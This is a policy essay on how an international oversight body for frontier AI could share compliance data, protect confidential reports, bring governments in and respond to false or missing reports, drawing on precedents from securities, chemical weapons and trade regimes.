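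The White House objected to foreigners testing Mythos 5.1 before the US government had, so better privacy technology would not have prevented the September block. A secure enclave could have hidden the model's weights from British examiners, but it would not have resolved that objection. The public learned of the block from a leak. It might otherwise have gone unnoticed because, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British government declines to give regular updates on which models its institute is testing.

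### How securities regulators handle requests

A better model is the memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted in 2002 to help securities regulators investigate fraud and insider trading across borders. It isn't legally binding either, but requests under it grew from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

The memorandum works partly because IOSCO checks each applicant's domestic law before admitting it. The applicant, itself a regulator, must show that it can obtain bank and trading records and pass them to foreign counterparts despite any domestic secrecy laws, and other regulators examine its answers. An AI agreement could require the same check, so that members discover any law that blocks sharing before they need the data.

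Suppose the Brazilian regulator suspects that someone used an account in Singapore for insider trading. It sends a written request that describes the facts, the purpose and the records it needs. Singapore may not refuse on the grounds that the conduct would be legal there. Brazil may use the records for the stated investigation and for related enforcement, including a criminal prosecution, but needs Singapore's consent for anything else. Brazil keeps the records confidential. If a court order or other legal demand would force it to disclose them, it warns Singapore first and claims any legal exemptions available.

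Singapore can refuse a request for assistance on four grounds: the request would require it to break its own law, it has already begun criminal proceedings or imposed final penalties against the same people over the same facts, the request does not follow the memorandum, or assistance would harm the public interest or an essential national interest. It must give its reasons.

The last ground would be too broad for AI, since a government could describe almost any fact about a frontier developer as an essential national interest. One way around this is to allow that ground only for follow-up requests, such as a request for the file behind one test. Members would agree to the quarterly report's fields when they joined and could not later refuse to supply them on general grounds of national interest. Even so, a memorandum cannot make an unwilling government cooperate. China's securities regulator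 joined IOSCO's memorandum in 2007, but American inspectors did not gain full access to the audit papers until 2022.

### Protecting the report after it arrives

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidential information because its inspectors enter commercial chemical plants. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. A member state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about activities on its territory. An AI oversight body could copy both rules, though five years may be too short for some secrets. For example, a method for getting a model to design a pathogen could still be dangerous much later, especially if the model's weights have leaked.

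Access logs help show whether staff obey the rules. EU law on police data requires automated systems to record when someone consults or discloses a record and why, and as far as possible who did it. If a member of an investigators' network tested a filter for a politician's name, such logs would record the test. But a log of every search would reveal what each country is worried about, so an independent auditor should review it and tell the sender only about misuse.

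Public-records laws could also expose the data. A journalist or a rival company could request the same report from whichever member's law requires the most disclosure. The US Securities Exchange Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission withhold records it obtained from a foreign regulator if that regulator states in good faith that disclosure would break its own law. The Commission still cannot withhold them from Congress. British law exempts information that another state or an international organisation supplied in confidence, unless the public interest favours disclosure. Every member of an AI agreement would need a similar exemption, and should publish the totals it can safely release.

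A developer facing a penalty in court must have a fair chance to challenge the evidence, and a compliance report containing only the line "biological test failed" gives it little to challenge. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the parties have to prove their case from the underlying facts. An AI agreement could similarly allow a compliance report to start an investigation but not to prove a violation in court. The national authority would then present evidence from its own files, under its country's rules for secret material.

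### Immunity and the injured company

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, the UN's archives are inviolable wherever they are, and its property is immune from search and every form of legal process unless it waives immunity. If an AI body had the same protection, its host country's police could not seize its servers, and an American court could not order it to hand over China's reports. Few governments would send sensitive data without that assurance.

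Legal protection for the international body's documents doesn't stop hackers or spies, and it may not cover documents that have left the body. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that documents of the International Tin Council lost their protection once someone with authority had passed them to outsiders. Copies held by national authorities would need protection under each member's own law.

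Immunity also leaves an injured company with few legal remedies. Suppose an employee of the international body copies the file on D-7K's unrepaired weaknesses, and a competitor obtains it. The developer cannot sue the body in an ordinary court. It could try to sue the employee, since selling secrets is unlikely to count as an official duty, but the evidence is probably in an archive that the court cannot open. The Chemical Weapons Convention states that its organisation is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A special commission considers disputes between the organisation and a member state, so a company would have to persuade its government to take up the case.

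The UN convention requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims, but this has not always helped the people harmed. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims in 2013 as "not receivable", and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity from their lawsuit.

International organisations have different degrees of immunity in court. In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered it important whether claimants had a reasonable alternative to a national court. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that American law gives some organisations only the immunity of foreign governments, which does not cover certain commercial activities. An AI body's liability would depend on its founding treaty and where it had its headquarters.

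If the immunity were removed, a lawsuit over one leak could give the company's lawyers access to other countries' files. Private arbitration is a better compromise. The treaty could let companies bring claims themselves before arbitrators with security clearances, and members could contribute to a fund that pays the awards. The fund would need a cap, since one training method could be worth more than the body's annual budget, so a company with a very valuable secret would still bear part of the loss.

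### Clauses for a data-sharing article

No existing agreement contains all the clauses below. Four of them adapt the IOSCO memorandum, seven draw on other treaties, laws or a court judgment, and the last has no close model.

| Clause | Dispute it prevents | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Each member passes a law that permits the listed fields before its first report | A developer sues its authority for unlawful disclosure, or officials refuse to send the report for fear of prosecution | IOSCO's check of domestic law |
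| The body may demand only the listed fields on a schedule and must justify anything further | Members accuse the body of gradually collecting trade secrets | Article 78's test of strict necessity |
| Receivers may use data only to judge compliance, unless the sender consents | A trade ministry or an army uses the reports against the country that sent them | IOSCO's limits on use |
| Nobody forwards data without the sender's written consent | A member's ally receives secrets that the sender would never have given it | A stricter form of Article 78's duty to consult |
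| A member that withholds an item declares it and gives the legal ground | Governments argue over whether a blank means secrecy, neglect or nothing to report | IOSCO's duty to give reasons, and nuclear withdrawal rules |
| Keys to coded names stay with the national authority | An evaluator complains, and a data regulator halts all reports from that country | The separation of codes and names in *EDPS v SRB* |
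| Members receive notice of staff clearances, and an auditor reviews access logs | After a leak, each office blames another | The chemical weapons annex and EU police-data law |
| A receiver warns the sender of any legal demand and claims the available exemptions | A litigant obtains one country's report through another country's courts | IOSCO's confidentiality rule |
| A report can open an investigation but cannot prove a violation in court | A developer is punished on evidence it cannot examine | American rules on accident reports |
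| The body's archives are inviolable, and members protect their own copies equally | The host country seizes the archive, or a court treats a member's copy as unprotected | The UN convention of 1946 |
| Companies can take claims for leaks to closed arbitration, backed by a fund | A company has a proven loss and no court to hear it | The UN's duty to settle private claims |
| A member that suspends sharing notifies the others at once, with a reason and a review date | Partners learn from the press that access has ended and cannot tell whether it will return | None |

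The suspension clause would apply to follow-up requests and model access, but the quarterly report would continue. The clause would not have made the White House let British examiners test Mythos 5.1. But Britain would have had formal notice and a review date, and other members would have known that nobody outside the United States had tested the model.

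## Bringing states in and responding to breaches

Rules on sharing data have no force until governments accept them, and neither the United States nor China has promised to send an international body anything like a compliance report. But since June 2026, other governments, scientists and AI companies have called for such a body, and work on creating one could begin at several upcoming meetings.

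### Where the diplomacy stands

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the official text closest to two-layer oversight. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models reach certain capabilities. The call doesn't specify those capabilities, and Hindustan Times points out that it creates no agency.

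The 22 names represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Italy and Poland didn't either. The Netherlands and Germany, which supply lithography machines and optics to chipmakers, signed, but Japan and South Korea did not. The group therefore includes many countries that buy frontier AI but few that make it. Britain has since moved a little closer with the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the two governments promise more dialogue on compatible international rules but take on no legal obligations.

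About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, they want a body that sets containment standards for models with hacking skills and keeps a registry of significant incidents. They want the registry to be public eventually. It is probably the easiest part of any of these proposals to set up, because it needs a common reporting form and someone to receive the reports, but no inspectors or chip counts.

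OpenAI had asked for more in June, when its chief executive and chief scientist said they wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Developers' support is useful because they hold the evidence, but OpenAI cannot commit the US government. The accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and has no formal enforcement. The companies made their promises to the White House, so other governments gain no right to see the auditors' findings.

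The US government is wary of international oversight of AI. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

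China prefers the UN and has also built its own organisation. The World AI Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*), and a later count of 38 suggests it is growing.

In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by 79 votes to 57. The Russian agency TASS reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft excludes military AI and opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, and that the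 EU thought it tried to influence a separate UN process too early. Norway voted against the draft two months after asking UN members to explore a new institution. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. These governments might therefore still accept a UN body, though the vote shows how easily disputes over procedure can divide one.

The General Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December, and the second Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. The scientific panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms. The panel can assess evidence but has no power to inspect anyone.

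The two leading powers, the United States and China, also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

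### Treaty or declaration

A treaty can bind later governments, protect the body's archives from national courts and oblige each member to change its law, but it may never take effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first and some, including the United States and China, have not. A preparatory commission already runs about 300 monitoring stations, so technical work can begin before a treaty takes effect.

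A declaration does not need ratification, and neither did the Financial Action Task Force. A declaration can also support trade restrictions, as in the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. Governments first met in May 2000, adopted the scheme by declaration in November 2002 and began applying it in January 2003. Each put the rules into its own law, and members trade rough diamonds only with other members.

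A declaration gives the body no immunity, which is a drawback for AI. The host country could grant some by statute, but other members' courts would not have to respect it. A body that starts this way should therefore hold only incident notices and quarterly reports, and store nothing a rival would want to steal until there is a treaty. Site visits and arbitration for leaked secrets could also wait for the treaty.

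The founders also have to decide how many governments to invite. Stubb told Politico he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody rejected the body just for being part of the UN. Støre hoped the G7 would take up the matter, as would the G20 when Britain holds its presidency. A group the size of the G20 would include both the United States and China and could act faster than 193 countries. But most of the countries that voted for the Russian draft would have no seat, and they already have a Chinese-led organisation to turn to.

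A small founding group could reduce this resentment by publishing its entry conditions and admitting any country that meets them. Existing members should not be able to veto new ones, because two rivals could then keep out each other's allies.

### Why a government would join

Under Trager's certification scheme, members restrict trade with countries that lack a certificate. Similarly, members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol stopped trading chemicals that damage the ozone layer with non-members, but they could treat a non-member as a member if it met the same limits and supplied the data. Every UN member state eventually joined. The chemicals had substitutes and few manufacturers, which made agreement much easier than it will be for AI. The provision for non-members would still be worth copying, since a US government that objects to global governance on principle could file reports without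 joining and keep its developers' access to members' markets.

Governments can also attach the condition to chips and the rental of computing power. The United States already restricts both for its own purposes. On 16 November it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

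That exemption depends on who owns the data centre rather than how well it is supervised. Under a certification scheme, Singapore could get licences more easily by keeping an accurate chip registry and identifying the customers of its cloud companies. Singaporean and American operators would get the same treatment, and importing countries would have a reason to build a competent authority. But the United States would have to give up some control over who buys its chips, and it may not want to.

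Countries with no AI industry need a different reason to join. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. A shared laboratory could test models in languages that developers neglect, train officials and lend examiners to small authorities. Suppose it cost $50 million a year and members paid in the same proportions as for the UN's regular budget. Each of the least developed countries pays at most 0.01% of that budget, so none would pay more than $5,000 a year. The United States pays 22%, and if it stayed out, every other member's share would rise by about 28%.

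#### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one member's goods or services worse than another's, or from banning imports or exports of goods. Trade measures against uncertified countries could do both. The rules allow exceptions, for instance to protect human life or health, but a government may not use them to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position.

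The closest precedent is a 1989 US law that barred shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's purpose but ruled against how the government applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and refused certificates without written reasons or a chance to appeal. The government then agreed to accept other programmes that worked about as well as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

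An AI scheme would also certify countries, so it should accept different laws that achieve the same result, offer to negotiate with every country and explain each refusal. Open membership would also help. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an agreement to protect dolphins did not count as an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. Chip standards set by an invitation-only group might also fail to count as international standards.

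Governments could instead claim the WTO's exception for essential security interests, which fits chips with military uses better than chatbots. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review such claims at least in part, while the United States maintains that each government judges for itself. A dispute over such a claim might never be settled, because the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear a new case since December 2019.

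A waiver would be safer. WTO members granted one for the diamond scheme in 2003, but they normally decide by consensus, so China or the United States could block one for AI.

#### If the United States or China stays out

Without the United States, the founding group could still refuse untested products, but it would learn little about models that American developers use only internally. Chip controls would be a weak threat, since American companies design most of the advanced chips that the members need. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, but doing so would damage its own industry and invite retaliation, so nobody would expect it to.

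If China stayed out, American opponents of the scheme could say it restrained only one side. Restrictions on sales would also do little about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese-led organisation might start issuing its own certificates, and governments would then choose whichever was easier to get. The two bodies could use the same incident numbers and report fields even if they never accepted each other's judgements.

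If the United States and China both stayed outside, the body could still usefully run an incident registry and a testing laboratory, and set conditions for products sold in member countries. It could not verify a limit on frontier training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a US-Chinese arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel is a more realistic start. If its notices used the international body's form, the two governments could later send copies to everyone else without negotiating a new form.

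### What follows a false, late or missing report

The steps below combine several existing procedures, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Step | When it applies | Who decides | Time allowed | What information moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A report is late, missing or inconsistent with other records | The body's staff | 10 days | A short private answer |
| Clarification | The answer leaves a significant gap | The head of staff, with technical advisers | 20 days | Totals, and a few entries from committed records |
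| Special review | The gap could hide a regulated model, or the state has stopped reporting | An independent panel, unless three-quarters of the governing council object | 45 days | Reviewers see evidence on site and take away only conclusions |
| Public finding | The review ends, or the state refuses it | The same panel | 15 days | "Met", "not met" or "inconclusive", with reasons |
| Suspension of data exchange | The state refuses a review or doesn't correct a breach | The council, without the accused state's vote | 15 days | The state receives nothing but still has to report |
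| Trade measures | The breach continues | Each member under its own law, up to a limit the council sets | 30 days | Nothing further |

The early steps have to be routine. If 30 countries report every quarter and the automatic checks wrongly flag 5% of reports, the staff will send six groundless queries a year, which is a good reason to keep queries private.

The panel's power to begin a review is meant to avoid a weakness in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, any member can demand an inspection of another member at short notice, and the executive council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters vote. No member has made such a demand since the convention took effect in 1997, probably in part because doing so amounts to publicly accusing another government. If a review began automatically when a gap exceeded an agreed size, no government would have to accuse another.

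A late report often means that an authority has too few staff, and the right response may be to lend it some. Other states can also combine help with pressure. When Russia could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time in the 1990s, the other members of the Montreal Protocol restricted its exports of those chemicals while donors paid to close the factories.

A missing report needs a firmer rule. If failing to report had no consequences, a government whose developer had failed a test would not report. The country's certificate should therefore lapse without a vote after, say, 90 days with no report. A false report requires some judgement about why it was false. An authority that corrects its own error before anyone asks should get a note in the record but no penalty, or it will learn not to correct its errors.

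Together, the six steps take up to 135 days. In that time, frontier training compute would grow by about two-thirds at the recent rate, and a developer could finish a training run. The state should therefore have to preserve the relevant logs during a review, and exporters should withhold new chips.

#### A gap of 12,000 chips

Suppose country A reports 40,000 advanced chips, but the manufacturers' sales records show deliveries of 52,000. At the rate of use assumed in the earlier compute accounts, the missing 12,000 chips could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

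The international body sends a query. Country A's authority replies that 5,000 of the chips went on to country B, 1,000 faulty ones went back to the manufacturer, and 2,000 are still in crates. The body can check all of this without seeing country A's files. Country B confirms the arrivals, the manufacturer confirms the returns, and inspectors open a random selection of crates in a warehouse where no computer is running.

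That leaves 4,000 chips, which could do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This is still above the threshold, so the body asks for clarification. (With 3,000 chips the figure would be 9.3 × 10^24, and a corrected report might have been enough.)

The authority also committed to its chip registry with a hash tree when it filed its report. The body now takes the serial numbers of the 44,000 chips that should be running in the country, picks 40 at random and asks the authority to show that each is in the registry. An opened entry shows only a serial number, because the owner and location have separate commitments. One in 11 of the chips is unregistered, so the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one unregistered chip.

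Suppose it includes four. The manufacturer tells country A's authority, but not the international body, who bought them. All four went to the same leasing company, and the authority's inspectors find 4,000 chips in a data centre whose tenant, an AI developer, never registered.

The panel opens a special review because the chips could have trained a regulated model. Two reviewers, one from a third country, visit the site with the authority's staff. They count the racks and read the power meter while covers hide the screens. The authority itself examines the developer's logs and tests the model. The body receives the number of chips, an upper bound on how much computing they did, and the test result.

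The panel then publishes a finding that Country A's report was incomplete, that A has corrected it and that there is no evidence the authority knew about the chips. Country A penalises the developer under its own law, and the next audit closely examines how the authority searches for unregistered companies. Other members have no reason to suspend anything.

If the authority instead replied that the armed forces have the 4,000 chips, it would have to declare that number under the military exemption. If it refused to answer or to admit the reviewers, the panel would have to publish an inconclusive finding, and the council could suspend data exchange because of the refusal.

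The diamond scheme resolved a similar conflict. In 2004 it removed the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more rough diamonds than it could show it had mined or imported. The country fixed its controls and rejoined in 2007.

### Objections to having an international body at all

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks the Stubb-Støre call will take too long, because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants existing European law and laws against hacking enforced now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

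Spielkamp is right that governments should not wait. His programme would supply the lower layer of two-layer oversight, which depends on strong national enforcement. But European law gives Europe little control over a model that an American company has not released there. The objection that international oversight is slow is fair for a new treaty but weaker for an incident registry, which governments could start by declaration. No version of the international body would be fast enough to stop a rogue agent, so that job should remain with developers and national emergency teams.

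Others suspect that the rules would protect today's leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for international action to slow development, and a company that is ahead may gain if everyone slows down. Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If reporting cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies, and the shared laboratory could test newcomers' models for free.

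The same suspicion exists between countries, where it is harder to address. A limit on training would leave the United States and China ahead, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons. Giving other countries chips and testing capacity would only partly compensate them. A government that expects to catch up will probably want the limit to expire or be renegotiated on a set date.

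Governments also fear that inspectors will spy, and Iran's experience since 2025 has given them more reason to. Compliance metadata should add little to what foreign intelligence services already know about a large developer. Special reviews are riskier, because a rival could request one to see inside a particular building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council charge a state for an inspection if the state abused its right to request one. An AI body could do the same, and could choose reviewers from countries that neither side considers a rival. A state with one very secret site may still prefer an inconclusive finding to a visit. The scheme has to let the state refuse the visit, but the state would then be suspended.

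Critics also have the opposite worry, that people may trust the body too much. Suppose ten certified countries each have a 5% chance of hiding a forbidden training run in a given year, and the body detects half of such runs. The chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, even though every certificate looks sound. The body could test itself by asking a few members to plant harmless errors in their reports, then publishing the share its staff missed. The results would sometimes be embarrassing, but governments could use them to decide how far to rely on the certificates and how much to keep spending on their own checks.
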